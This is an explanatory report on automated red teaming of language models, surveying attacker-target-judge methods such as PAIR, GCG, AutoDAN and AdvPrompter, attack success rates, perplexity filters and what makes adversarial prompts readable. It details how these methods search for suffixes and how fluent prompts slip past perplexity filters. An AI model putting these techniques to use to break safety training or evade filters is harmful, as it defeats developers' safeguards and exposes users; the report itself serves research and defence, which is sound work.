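# Human-Readable Adversarial Prompts and How Much Human Work Automated Red Teaming Needs

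## Jailbreaks, red teaming and the claim that people can be left out

In automated red teaming, computer programs, usually language models, write prompts that make another language model break its safety rules. Developers use it to find failures they can fix, and researchers use it to compare how well models and their defences resist these prompts. It grew out of manual red teaming, in which people write the prompts themselves.

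"Red teaming" was originally a military term. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) traces the practice to simulations that the United States ran in the 1960s to anticipate Soviet threats. The term is used more loosely in AI. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, defines it as a structured process of probing AI systems for harmful capabilities, harmful outputs and threats to infrastructure. *STAR* (2024), a paper on red teaming methods, adopts this definition. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes manual, automated and mixed testing. In mixed testing, people write a first set of prompts and a program generates more from them. OpenAI had used all three kinds by November 2024. Mixed and automated testing are not fully distinct, because someone also has to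 write the instructions that an automated attacker follows.

### Refusal, jailbreaks and prompt injections

A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) from an enormous amount of text, much of it from the internet and some of it vile. With only this training, the model will continue a request for abuse or criminal advice much as it continues any other text. Developers therefore train it further. In the usual procedure, people compare pairs of replies, a second model learns from their choices to score replies, and the developer adjusts the first model until its scores improve. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) note in *HarmBench*, a standard test for attacks and defences, that such training often produces a refusal mechanism, in which the model identifies a request as harmful and declines it. Many developers also add filters that check the model's inputs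 and outputs.

A model trained to refuse plainly harmful requests gives a high probability to declining them, but nothing guarantees that this probability stays high when the wording changes. Wolf and colleagues (2023) conjectured that any training that weakens a behaviour without removing it leaves the model open to attack through its prompts. The experiments in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) fit that conjecture but don't prove it.

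An adversarial prompt is any input written to make a model do what its developer trained or instructed it not to do. If the user is the attacker and wants content that the model would normally refuse, the prompt is a jailbreak. In an early family of jailbreaks, the user asked the model to speak as a malevolent character. A prompt injection overrides the developer's or user's instructions, and it often reaches the model through something other than the user's own message. For example, someone might hide an order in a web page that a user asks an assistant to summarise. If the assistant carries out the order, the user is the victim. These terms are not quite settled. *AdvPrompter* (Paulus, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2024) describes adding words to the end of a harmful request as an attack "by injection", but this report would call that a jailbreak.

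### Attacker, target and judge

In most automated methods, an attacker model writes a prompt, the target model (the one under test) replies, and a judge decides whether the reply counts as a failure. Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, describe the goal as a search for a prompt *P* such that JUDGE(*P*, *R*) = 1, where *R* is the target's reply to *P*. Their method, PAIR, searches in four steps.

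1. The attacker model receives a harmful objective, along with instructions on how to go about its task, and writes a candidate prompt.
2. The target model replies. It sees the candidate prompt alone, with no memory of earlier attempts.
3. The judge reads prompt and reply and returns 1 for a jailbreak or 0 for anything else.
4. After a 0, the program adds the prompt, the reply and the score to the attacker's conversation, and the attacker writes a new prompt in the light of them.

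The program stops at the first success or when it reaches its limit. The published experiments ran 30 conversations in parallel, each with at most three rounds, so no objective used more than 90 queries to the target. Chao and colleagues say the method often succeeds in fewer than twenty queries, though their averages per success range from 10 on Vicuna, an open model of the time, to 56 on Meta's Llama-2.

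They also describe the process as running "without a human in the loop", which is accurate for the loop itself. But before it could start, the researchers wrote three sets of instructions for the attacker, based on role-play, logical appeal and appeals to authority, with worked examples and explanations of why such prompts might succeed. Three expert annotators also labelled 100 prompts and replies beforehand so the team could choose a judge.

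The crudest judge of whether an attack succeeded is a list of phrases. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) lists apologies and stock refusals, and an attack counts as successful if none of them appears in the reply. Other judges are classifiers (programs trained to sort text into classes), language models with a written rubric, or people, and all of these methods, including the phrase list, make mistakes.

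### Counting successes

The usual summary of an experiment is the attack success rate. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found it in 66 of them. Mazeika and colleagues define it, for a harmful behaviour *y* and prompts *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, as

ASR = (1/*n*) × Σ *c*(*f*(*x*ᵢ), *y*),

where *f*(*x*ᵢ) is the target's reply to the *i*-th prompt and *c* is a judge that returns 1 if the reply exhibits the behaviour and 0 if it does not. In plain words, it is the share of prompts that worked.

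Some papers count the requests that were answered instead of the prompts that worked. If a program tries twenty prompts on each of ten harmful requests, and twelve of the 200 attempts succeed, spread over six requests, the success rate is 6% per attempt (12/200) and 60% per request (6/10). A reader who doesn't know which rate a paper reports can be off by a factor of ten. The rate per request matters more for an attacker who can keep trying, while the rate per attempt shows how reliable a single prompt is.

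The choice moves published results too. Zou and colleagues tried several attack strings on GPT-4 in 2023. Their best single string worked on 34.5% of 388 harmful requests; when they counted a request as broken if any of their four strings worked, the figure in their table rose to 46.9%. (The running text of the same paper says 53.6%.)

### What an attacker can see

How a program searches for prompts depends on what it can learn about the target model, and Paulus and colleagues name three levels of access. With *whitebox* access, the attacker has the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. A program can use the weights to compute gradients, which indicate how a small change to the prompt would shift the probability of a given reply, and so which changes are worth trying. With *graybox* access, the attacker lacks the weights but can see the probability that the target assigns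 to each token of a reply, which is enough to tell whether one failed prompt came closer to working than another. With *blackbox* access, the attacker can only send text and read the replies, like an ordinary user of a chat product.

PAIR needs only the last of these. A method that depends on gradients can still be used against a closed model through a transfer attack, in which the program finds a prompt on a model whose weights are public and then tries it on the closed one. A developer testing its own model has all three kinds of access, so these limits mainly affect outsiders.

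### From hired testers to programs

Before 2022, the attackers were nearly always people, either paid annotators or members of the public. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay in 2016 after users provoked it into posting racist messages, and Tay became the standard example of a failure that testing before release had missed.

The best-documented manual effort is Anthropic's. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States, asked them to make an AI assistant behave badly, and collected 38,961 attacks. Most of the workers came through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for five conversations. At that rate, wages for the whole collection would total roughly $58,000 to $74,000. A company that trains large models can afford this, but the estimate excludes the researchers' own time, and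 the attacks were written only against the models of that time. Ganguli and colleagues called the fully manual approach "expensive (and possibly slow) to do at scale".

The work had problems besides its cost. About 50 of the workers produced some 80% of the attacks. Some workers filled in a template, swapping one word for another to get through more paid tasks per hour. Others asked about bombs or drug synthesis, and the researchers did not know whether these workers had the expertise to tell a dangerous answer from a useless one. Reviewers who rated a sample of the conversations again agreed poorly on which attacks had succeeded, a problem that remains when a program writes the prompts. Fleiss's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect, was 0.32 on the five-point scale and at best 0.55 on a yes-or-no version.

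DeepMind's *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) automated the writing of test cases because human annotation is expensive, which limits their number and variety. One language model wrote questions, a chatbot built on a 280-billion-parameter model answered them, and a classifier picked out the offensive replies. In the simplest version, the attacker model received a one-line prompt to continue a list of questions. It wrote 500,000 different questions, of which 18,444 (3.7%) drew an offensive reply. A person typically needed a few minutes to find a prompt that worked for a new kind of test.

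These questions were fluent English, though readability later came to look like a new achievement. The target was fairly easy to attack, however, because it was a chatbot steered by a hand-written introduction, without the refusal training that later products received. When Perez and colleagues rewarded the attacker for provoking offensive replies, the success rate rose above 40%, but the questions became much less varied, and 78% of them contained the word "invisible". The process also still depended on people, because the classifier had learned what counts as offensive from conversations that crowdworkers wrote for an earlier study. Manual and automated testing probed different weaknesses, and Perez and colleagues presented their method as a complement to manual testing. They had some evidence for that view, since 36% of the human-written questions in their comparison were themselves offensive,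 against 2.3% of those from the simplest automated version.

Later writers have made the cost argument more forcefully. Mazeika and colleagues wrote in 2024 that companies relied on manual red teaming and that it "suffers from poor scalability". Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari still give the same reason for automating in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026), but they also favour keeping people in charge of strategy.

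### GCG and its gibberish

In July 2023, Zou and colleagues published Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the method that did most to establish automated attacks on safety-trained models. GCG leaves the harmful request unchanged and adds a suffix, a short string of tokens that a program chooses.

The program needs something to aim at. Asking for one particular harmful text would be too narrow, since many different texts would answer the request. GCG aims instead at the beginning of the reply: an agreeable opening that repeats what the user asked for. If the model can be brought to start that way, it will usually carry on with the content. The repetition matters, because a suffix that merely made the model agreeable might do so by changing the subject. As a formula, GCG looks for the suffix that minimises

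*L* = −log *p*(agreeable opening | request + suffix),

and *L* falls as the opening becomes more probable.

The program starts with an arbitrary 20-token suffix and changes one token per round. It uses the gradient to shortlist 256 promising replacements for each position. It then picks 512 single-token swaps at random from these shortlists, runs the model on each, keeps the swap with the lowest *L*, and repeats from the new suffix. After 500 rounds it has tested about 256,000 candidates. GCG needs the model's weights to compute the gradient. Without the gradient, the program would have to pick replacements at random from the whole vocabulary at every position. To find one suffix that works on many requests and several models, the program adds up the losses and searches for a suffix that lowers the total.

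On 2023 models, a single GCG suffix fitted to 25 requests worked on 98% of 100 new ones with Vicuna-7B and on 84% with Llama-2-7B-Chat. Suffixes built on open models also transferred to closed ones. They worked on 86.6% of requests with GPT-3.5, counting a request if any of four suffixes succeeded, but on only 2.1% with Claude 2. These models are now old, and even for them the success rates are less reliable than they look. When Chao and colleagues ran GCG on Llama-2-7B-Chat with a different judge and 100 requests, it succeeded on 2%. Wan and colleagues got 4.2% on the same model in 2026, based on one annotator's labels. The experiments used different requests and judges, so the lower rates don't show that the attack became less effective over time. Mazeika and colleagues found that changing only the length of the reply the target generates could change success rates by up to 30%.

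GCG generates its suffixes automatically, but one of the researchers reworded the requests that had failed on GPT-3.5. This took at most 30 seconds per request, and nearly all of them then succeeded. The suffixes are mostly gibberish. Zou and colleagues noticed fragments that almost made sense, including one that seemed to be an instruction to restate the first sentence with a word of agreement, but they acknowledged that other suffixes had much less structure.

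Gibberish prompts are easy to filter, because a filter can catch them by their perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model, without knowing anything about the attack. Developers also learn little from them about what real users might type, which is why Perez and colleagues required well-formed language from the start. Chao and colleagues added that readable prompts should transfer better between models, because they work through their meaning. Their evidence was mixed. Prompts that PAIR had found on Vicuna worked on GPT-4 for 27% of requests, against 4% for GCG's, but on GPT-3.5 GCG was slightly ahead, 57% to 52%.

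After GCG, researchers wanted a method that likewise needed no human authors but produced prose a person could have written. By April 2024, Paulus and colleagues had reported achieving both with an attacker model that produced each readable suffix in one or two seconds and, they said, had learned to imitate human phrasing "without any human guidance". Such work has led to the claim that programs can write readable, effective prompts with so little human labour that testing can expand without a matching increase in people.

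## What "human-readable" means and how it is measured

Paulus and colleagues describe their suffixes as human-readable, but they measured how probable the text was under a second language model. Their comparison of seven attack methods has a readability column, with a tick for every method except GCG. A tick could mean several different things.

### Six properties

Papers on adversarial prompts use "readable", "fluent", "natural" and "stealthy" for at least six properties, and a prompt can have some of them without the others.

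- A prompt is *predictable* if a language model gives a high probability to each token, given the tokens before it.
- It is *grammatical* if it follows the rules of its language.
- It is *meaningful* if a reader can tell what it states or asks for.
- It is *coherent* if its parts belong together, so that a suffix continues the request instead of changing the subject.
- It is *innocent-looking* if a reader who doesn't know its purpose would not suspect a bad one.
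- It is *explicable* if a reader can say why it makes the target model fail.

A program can estimate predictability and check grammar. Judging meaning, coherence and innocence requires a human reader or a language model standing in for one. Explicability is the hardest to establish, because an explanation can sound right and be wrong. The way to test an explanation is to rewrite the prompt, keeping the supposed cause, and check whether the attack still works.

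### Perplexity

The usual number for readability is perplexity, which measures only predictability. The survey *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (2024) nevertheless defines it as a measure of "readability and fluency". For a text of *n* tokens, *x*₁ to *x*ₙ,

PPL = exp(−(1/*n*) × Σ log *p*(*x*ᵢ | *x*₁ … *x*ᵢ₋₁)),

where *p* is the probability that the model gives to a token after reading the earlier ones.

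Suppose a model assigns the four tokens of a text probabilities of 0.2, 0.1, 0.25 and 0.05. Their product is 0.00025, its inverse is 4,000, and the fourth root of 4,000 is about 8, which is the text's perplexity. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among about eight equally likely tokens at each step. If each of the four tokens had a probability of 0.0001, the perplexity would be 10,000. GCG's gibberish falls in that range.

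The perplexity score depends on both the text and the model that supplies the probabilities. According to the same survey, papers that propose attacks tend to use the target model to compute it, while papers that propose defences tend to use one strong model throughout. *GASP* (2024), which presents another method for writing readable suffixes, scored its suffixes with several models and found low perplexity with all of them. The paper offers this result as confirmation of its "readability claims". The result rules out a quirk of one model, but it does not establish that the suffixes mean anything.

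*One Leak Away* (2025) uses no human judgement and counts a jailbreak prompt as natural if its perplexity is below 150. Such a cut-off is hard to defend. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to score three short sentences. "This film is good" had a perplexity of 136.60, "This film is bad" had 237.38, and "This film is goodd" had 1,044.97. A cut-off of 150 would accept only the first, although the second is equally good English and almost anyone could read the third easily. Perplexity scores differ between models, so the same cut-off might treat these sentences differently with another model, but any cut-off will produce similar errors.

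Errors in the other direction matter more for the claim about readable attacks, because a very predictable text can still be meaningless. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025) measured exceptionally low perplexity in the replies of two weak models, Dolly and Fox, and traced it to repetition. Repetitive prompts can also have low perplexity. GCG starts its search with a row of twenty exclamation marks, and in an early experiment with GPT-2, requests that still ended in this row had a perplexity below 18. A later variant of GCG, described in *A Closer Look at Adversarial Suffix Learning for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2025), tends to pick formatting tokens. Its suffixes have lower perplexity than GCG's but are still nonsense.

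### Perplexity filters and their false alarms

A perplexity filter blocks any incoming prompt whose perplexity is above a threshold. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any request in AdvBench, a list of plainly worded harmful requests, so every request on that list passes. The filter is meant to catch strange text, and the target model is supposed to refuse the other harmful requests. At most 1% of the GCG prompts got through the filter on any of five open models from 2023.

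Because perplexity is an average, a long ordinary prompt can hide a short strange passage. A 20-token request with a perplexity of 30, followed by a 20-token suffix with a perplexity of 10,000, has a combined perplexity of about 550. If the request is 180 tokens long instead, the combined perplexity drops to about 54, assuming the extra text leaves the suffix as improbable as before. A windowed filter avoids this by scoring short stretches separately and blocking the prompt if any stretch exceeds the threshold. With ten-token windows, it blocked all the GCG prompts in the same experiments.

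The filters also block some harmless prompts. On harmless instructions from AlpacaEval, a collection of typical requests to assistants, the plain filter blocked 6.3% on average and the windowed filter 8.9%. The rate varied with the model used to compute the probabilities. The windowed filter blocked 16% of the instructions with Guanaco and 2.5% with ChatGLM. *Baseline Defenses* argues that dropping one harmless query in ten would be unacceptable for any provider, and suggests using the filter to decide which prompts need further checks.

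Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, examined what causes the false alarms. They used GPT-2 to score 1,407 GCG prompts and about 175,000 ordinary ones. Nearly 90% of the GCG prompts had a perplexity above 1,000, but some ordinary prompts scored ten times higher than these. Those ordinary prompts were single words and short phrases, especially ones containing code, mathematics, misspellings or a language other than English. Because most of them were short, whereas a GCG suffix always makes a prompt longer, they trained a classifier on perplexity and length together. It caught 355 of the 359 working-style GCG prompts in the test set, but none of the 23 human-written jailbreaks, which had the perplexity of normal text.

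An attacker who knows about the filter can add perplexity to the quantity that the search minimises. *Baseline Defenses* tested this with GCG. When perplexity had a weight of 10%, the prompts nearly always passed the plain filter but passed the windowed one only about a fifth of the time. With a higher weight, the attack stopped working. In 2023, it was therefore hard for a method that swaps single tokens to find prompts that had low perplexity and also succeeded, and the filter looked like a serious obstacle.

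A prompt's overall perplexity no longer reliably shows whether it is adversarial. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) tested a perplexity filter at five thresholds on 3,000 records of semantic jailbreaks, which work through their meaning. The filter flagged none of the records, although 346 were successful jailbreaks. Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026) point out in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* that even attacks that search for a suffix can now match ordinary prompts in overall perplexity. Their detector tracks the model's uncertainty about the next token through the user's text. It ignores isolated spikes, which ordinary text also has, and raises an alarm if the uncertainty keeps drifting upwards. *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* also abandons the single score for the whole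 prompt and looks for improbable tokens one by one.

*An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) keeps the threshold but changes the score. It objects that perplexities from different language models are not comparable and that nobody can interpret them, so it uses counts of short token sequences instead. For pairs of tokens (bigrams), the probability of a token is the number of times it follows the previous token in a large body of text, divided by the number of times the previous token occurs. The perplexity formula stays the same, and anyone can look up which pair made a prompt improbable. The paper's threat model, which defines what an attacker may do, allows any prompt with a bigram perplexity below 38,276. A GPT-2 perplexity that high would mean gibberish, but bigram perplexities of ordinary text can reach this threshold because a single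 preceding token predicts so little.

### Four hard cases

The six properties are easiest to tell apart in prompts that have some of them to a high degree and lack others entirely. The judgements in the last column assume that the prompt works.

| Prompt | Predictable | Grammatical | Meaningful | Coherent | Innocent-looking | Explicable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fluent sentence that means nothing | Fairly | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
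| An encoded request | No | No | Once decoded | If it asks for decoding | No | Yes |
| A long role-play | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Usually |
| A plain harmful request | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

A language model asked to rate naturalness may well give a good mark to a sentence that is grammatical but meaningless, such as "The quiet invoice agreed to swim before its own Tuesday." The rating instructions in *SilentStriker* (2025), a paper on damaging models by altering bits in their memory, assign 60 to 80 points out of 100 to sentences that may have errors or "even be meaningless". This scale suits the paper's purpose of checking whether a damaged model still produces sentences at all. An attack paper that used such a scale would report high naturalness for meaningless suffixes, from which developers could learn nothing.

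An encoded request, such as one in a cipher, fails every automatic test of fluency, yet a reader can easily explain that it works by hiding the words that would have triggered a refusal. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2025) distinguishes *linguistic stealth*, measured by perplexity and grammar errors, from *semantic stealth*, measured mainly by whether a safety classifier considers the prompt harmless. Two attacks that disguise or encode the request, DRA and Cipher, scored 78.86 and 160.80 on the paper's count of grammar errors. Fluent attacks, by contrast, left their harmful purpose in plain view. The paper concludes that existing methods struggle to achieve both kinds of stealth, and uses this to argue for a new method that hides the request inside ordinary-looking text.

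A long role-play that casts the model as a character without rules is easy to understand, but its purpose shows. *HACK* (2025), a study of why models make things up, provides a little evidence that readers notice. Four annotators rated prompts from 1 (very neutral) to 5 (very leading or biased). Jailbreak-style prompts averaged 3.60, compared with 2.56 for prompts meant to be neutral. The panel was very small, and "leading" is only a rough proxy for "suspicious".

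A plain harmful request is as readable as text can be, but the target model has been trained to refuse it. A method that left the request unchanged would get an excellent perplexity score. Readability is therefore a useful measure of an attack only when combined with the attack's success on requests that the target refuses when asked directly.

### What human readers notice

The most detailed study of how people perceive adversarial text, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023), covers an older and simpler kind of attack. It tested nine methods that swap words in a film or service review until a classifier mistakes praise for criticism or the reverse. Most of the papers that introduced such attacks had used fewer than ten human raters or none, and few had tested whether the text looked natural.

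The study had 378 adult participants. Each first saw five altered and five untouched reviews in random order and judged whether a person had written each one or a computer had altered it. They suspected 60.33% of the altered reviews and 21.43% of the untouched ones, so an attack that reads as naturally as a real review would arouse suspicion about a fifth of the time. For the best of the nine methods, participants suspected 46.5% of the altered reviews.

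Participants also rated how clear each text was, on a scale from 1 to 4, and whether it was grammatical. They suspected 86.8% of the altered reviews they rated least clear and only 25.5% of those they rated clearest. But they suspected more of the altered reviews in which they saw no grammatical errors (73.0%) than of those in which they saw some (44.6%), perhaps because people expect real reviews to contain mistakes. An automatic grammar checker was no substitute for participants' judgments, since it found errors in 17.7% of the altered texts, while participants reported them in about 40%.

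This suggests that meaning deserves more weight than grammar for readable jailbreaks. The figures don't apply to jailbreaks, because the reviews had at most 50 words, the participants knew that a computer had altered some of them, and current attacker models write whole sentences instead of replacing single words in existing ones.

*Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows how much that last difference matters. It tested attacks meant to win higher scores from language models that grade answers, not jailbreaks. Sixteen annotators with expertise in the field, who knew which attacks to expect, tried to identify the manipulated answers. They spotted 95% to 100% of the answers with an inserted stock phrase and about half of those that had been padded. The most subtle attack put a preamble before the instructions of the model that wrote the answers, which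 changed the whole text instead of inserting anything into it. The annotators flagged 14% of these answers, compared with 12% of the untouched ones.

Human ratings of prompts meant to provoke harmful replies are scarcer. In *How Toxic Can You Get?* (2025), 81 people compared pairs of prompts for fluency, which the questionnaire defined as the "ease and clarity" with which one can read and understand a text. Prompts from EvoTox, the paper's own method for provoking toxic replies, did about as well as a human-validated reference set and significantly better than a set of jailbreak prompts and prompts from AutoDAN, an automated jailbreak method. The raters came from the researchers' personal and professional networks, and the question covered only clarity, so a prompt could do well and still look like an attack.

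A better questionnaire would have separate questions about these things, as one in a related field does. *TextCloak* (2026) alters texts so that nobody can train a model on them without permission. Three people and three language models separately rate the altered texts for signs of manipulation, fluency, and whether a legitimate user could still do the task. The same form would suit jailbreak prompts if a question about harmful intent were added.

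### Is readability worth having?

Researchers give four reasons for wanting readable prompts: such prompts get past filters, resemble real misuse, transfer between models and help developers fix models. The evidence is stronger for some of these reasons than for others.

Readable prompts can get past perplexity filters. In *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (2025), COLD-Attack, the only earlier method that optimised for fluency, still succeeded 26% of the time against such a filter, while three others never did. But its success rate fell to 1% and 4% under two other defences, which alter the prompt before the target model receives it. The advantage is therefore specific to perplexity filters, which a provider can't set very strictly without annoying ordinary users. A suffix also doesn't have to make sense to a person to pass the filter, as long as a language model assigns it a high probability.

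The argument from real misuse depends on who will read the prompt. Dyrmishi and colleagues had fake news and phishing in mind, where the text has to convince a person, so unnatural text fails even if it fools the classifier. In a jailbreak, only the attacker needs to see the prompt. *Baseline Defenses* argues that since people don't check what users type into a language model, "there is little value in making attacks invisible". That is broadly right for jailbreaks, although a moderator may look at a suspicious account, and a user may paste in text that someone else wrote.

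Gibberish also looks nothing like normal use. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) compared real chatbot conversations with strings made by a GCG-like search and found that perplexity separated the two almost perfectly. A developer who wants to know what ordinary users might stumble into should test with ordinary language. But people who set out to break a model can also use a cipher or copy a string they don't understand. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), an industry test, accounts for this with an automated evaluator that checks for encodings and other formats typical of jailbreaks and decodes them where necessary before scoring the harm.

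The claim that readable prompts transfer better between models has the weakest support. PAIR's readable prompts had no consistent advantage over GCG's suffixes, and the models in that comparison are now outdated. Paulus and colleagues report good transfer, but they attribute it to how their attacker model tailors each suffix to its request. GCG's transferable suffixes are both unreadable and the same for every request, so a comparison with them can't separate the effect of readability from the effect of tailoring.

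The *N-gram Perplexity Threat Model* paper adapted several well-known attacks to its bigram filter and compared them under the same limits. Attacks that search token by token, as GCG does, still beat those in which a language model writes fluent prose. A developer who tested only with readable prompts would therefore overestimate how robust the target model is.

Of the reasons to want readable prompts, repair demands the most, because developers need to be able to explain why a prompt works. They don't always need that understanding to train against an attack. Paulus and colleagues used their attacker model to generate prompts and trained target models to refuse them, which didn't require anyone to read the prompts. The targets became more resistant to the same attack, with their general knowledge largely intact. Understanding helps when developers want to fix failures that the program has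 not found yet, but a fluent prompt can mislead them about why it works. *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* attributes the survival of its own short suffixes to their meaning, which a paraphrase preserves, whereas rewriting destroys a trigger that depends on exact tokens. Developers can therefore test any readable prompt by rewording it. If it still works, they can look for other prompts that make the same appeal. If it stops working, its apparent meaning was probably not the cause, and they have learned little more from it than from gibberish.

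## How programs write readable attack prompts

GCG keeps whatever tokens make the target more likely to comply, so its suffixes are readable only by accident. Researchers have found three ways to make prompts readable. A program can penalise improbable text while it searches, start from jailbreaks that people wrote, or have a language model write the prompt, since language models usually produce ordinary sentences. Many methods combine these approaches.

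### A price on improbable text

AdvPrompter, the method of Paulus and colleagues, puts the wish for a readable attack into one quantity that the program minimises:

*L* = *A* + λ*R*.

*A* measures how far the target is from giving the wanted reply *y*, which, as in GCG, is an agreeable opening that repeats the request:

*A* = −Σ (1/*t*) log *p*(*y*ₜ | request, suffix, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁),

where *p* is the target's probability for each token. The weight 1/*t* makes the first token of the reply count fully, the second half as much and the tenth a tenth as much, because a model that has begun by agreeing usually carries on. *R* measures how improbable the suffix *q* is as a continuation of the request:

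*R* = −Σ log *p*₀(*q*ₜ | request, *q*₁ … *q*ₜ₋₁).

The probabilities *p*₀ come from a base model, a language model without chat or refusal training. Dividing *R* by the number of tokens and taking the exponential gives the perplexity of the suffix, so the penalty makes the search favor suffixes with low perplexity, the same quantity a perplexity filter measures.

λ sets how much readability (*R*) counts relative to the attack (*A*). Suppose one 20-token suffix is near-gibberish, with *A* = 2 and *R* = 140 (a perplexity of about 1,100), and another is fluent, with *A* = 10 and *R* = 60 (a perplexity of about 20). Their totals are equal at λ = 0.1. The program selects the near-gibberish suffix below that value and the fluent one above it. At λ = 0 only the attack counts, as in GCG. As λ grows, the best suffix approaches the base model's most probable continuation, whether or not it works on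 the target.

Paulus and colleagues set λ to 100 for most targets and to 150 for Llama-2-7B-Chat. If the formula were applied as written, the reply term would have almost no influence at these weights. Halving the probability of a single suffix token would add 69 to the total (100 × ln 2), probably more than the whole reply term, so the experiments must have scaled the terms in a way the formula doesn't show. Comparing targets doesn't isolate the effect of λ either, because the targets also differed in difficulty. Llama-2 had the highest λ and the least fluent suffixes, the opposite of what the formula predicts, but it was also by far the hardest target.

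A penalty on unreadable text can only help a search choose among the candidates it finds. In *AutoDAN*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) added a perplexity penalty to GCG and ran it many times with different penalty weights. Some runs produced fluent suffixes and some produced effective ones, but none produced a suffix that was both.

### Choosing one token after another

There are two proposed reasons why GCG has trouble writing readable prompts. First, it rewrites a string of fixed length, and a new token near the beginning can spoil the meaning of everything after it. Second, the number of readable choices varies by position. After "by", many words make a readable sentence, and the program can pick one that helps the attack, but after "by inject", almost the only readable continuation is "ing".

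Two unrelated methods from October 2023 are named AutoDAN, after "Do Anything Now", a role-play jailbreak that circulated among users. This report calls them AutoDAN-Zhu and AutoDAN-Liu, after their first authors. AutoDAN-Zhu writes the suffix from left to right, as a language model does. It adds each new token as follows.

1. It scores every token in the vocabulary by adding a weighted gradient, which estimates how much the token would help the attack, to the logarithm of the token's probability after the text so far. It keeps the best few hundred.
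2. It runs the model on each of these and computes the exact score, *w* × log *p*(wanted reply) + log *p*(token).
3. It draws one token at random, favouring high scores, and repeats the first two steps until the top candidate stops changing. Then it fixes the token and moves to the next position.

Maximising the score in step 2 is the same as minimising AdvPrompter's objective with λ = 1/*w*, one token at a time. The important difference from a penalised GCG is that readability already affects which candidates are shortlisted in step 1. When Zhu and colleagues shortlisted by gradient alone, nearly all the candidates were unreadable, leaving nothing fluent to choose from in step 2, and when they used probability alone, hardly any candidate helped the attack.

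Adding the two scores also gives the attack term more influence when many continuations are about equally probable. A small change in score is then enough to reorder them, but it has little effect when one continuation is far more probable than the rest. The attack term replaced four of the five leading candidates in an example of the first case and one in an example of the second.

Zhu and colleagues report that the suffixes had lower perplexity than typical user prompts, and that some used tactics familiar from hand-written jailbreaks, although the program started from scratch. The suffixes also transferred to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 better than GCG's when the search used a single open model. This is somewhat better evidence than the comparison between AdvPrompter and GCG that readable prompts transfer, because AutoDAN-Zhu and GCG can both produce one suffix for all requests, so tailoring to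 the request can't explain the difference. However, the two methods search differently, and the advantage depended on having little training data or only one model to search on. The target models are also three years old.

### Training an attacker on its own finds

AutoDAN-Zhu runs a new search for every suffix. AdvPrompter searches during training instead, and the trained attacker model then writes suffixes directly. The attacker starts as a copy of the base model, Llama-2-7B, and its training alternates between two steps.

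In the search step, the program builds a suffix for each training request, token by token. The attacker proposes 48 next tokens for each of four partial suffixes. The program computes *L* for all of them, draws four of the extended suffixes, favouring those with a low *L*, and repeats this until the suffixes are 30 tokens long. In the fine-tuning step, the program trains the attacker to give a higher probability to the suffixes the search found. It draws these from a store, favouring those that have a low *L* or have jailbroken the target.

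A better attacker proposes better tokens, which help the search find better suffixes, and these become better training examples for the attacker. At first the search did worse than AutoDAN-Zhu's, but late in training it did as well or better with far fewer calls to the target, using 192 candidates per position instead of about 2,000. It also needs only the target's probabilities (graybox access), not its gradients. Paulus and colleagues suggest that gradients matter less once the program considers only meaningful text, because few candidates are left.

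The results below are from 2024, on models that were modest even then. Each cell gives the share of 104 test requests on which a method succeeded within ten tries and on the first try, with the average perplexity of its suffixes in brackets. The figures for AutoDAN-Zhu and GCG are for suffixes shared across all requests.

| Target | AdvPrompter | AutoDAN-Zhu | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 87.5% / 33.4% (12) | 84.9% / 63.2% (76) | 82.7% / 36.7% (91,473) |
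| Vicuna-13B | 67.5% / 19.5% (16) | 78.4% / 23.1% (79) | 81.2% / 29.4% (104,750) |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 7.7% / 1.0% (87) | 2.1% / 1.0% (374) | 2.1% / 1.0% (106,375) |
| Mistral-7B | 96.1% / 54.3% (42) | 86.5% / 51.9% (57) | 99.0% / 46.2% (114,190) |
| Falcon-7B | 98.1% / 78.8% (10) | 90.3% / 60.8% (13) | 90.2% / 58.5% (89,474) |
| Pythia-12B | 100% / 80.3% (7) | 100% / 96.4% (17) | 100% / 96.8% (99,782) |

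AdvPrompter has a clear advantage over GCG in perplexity, but its success rates are mixed. It led on three of the six targets within ten tries, but on only two, Mistral and Falcon, on the first try. On Vicuna-7B, AutoDAN-Zhu succeeded almost twice as often as AdvPrompter on the first try. AdvPrompter's low ten-try success rate on Llama-2 rose to 46.1% when the attacker first trained on suffixes that the search had found against Vicuna-13B, but the perplexity of its suffixes also rose, from 87 to 159.

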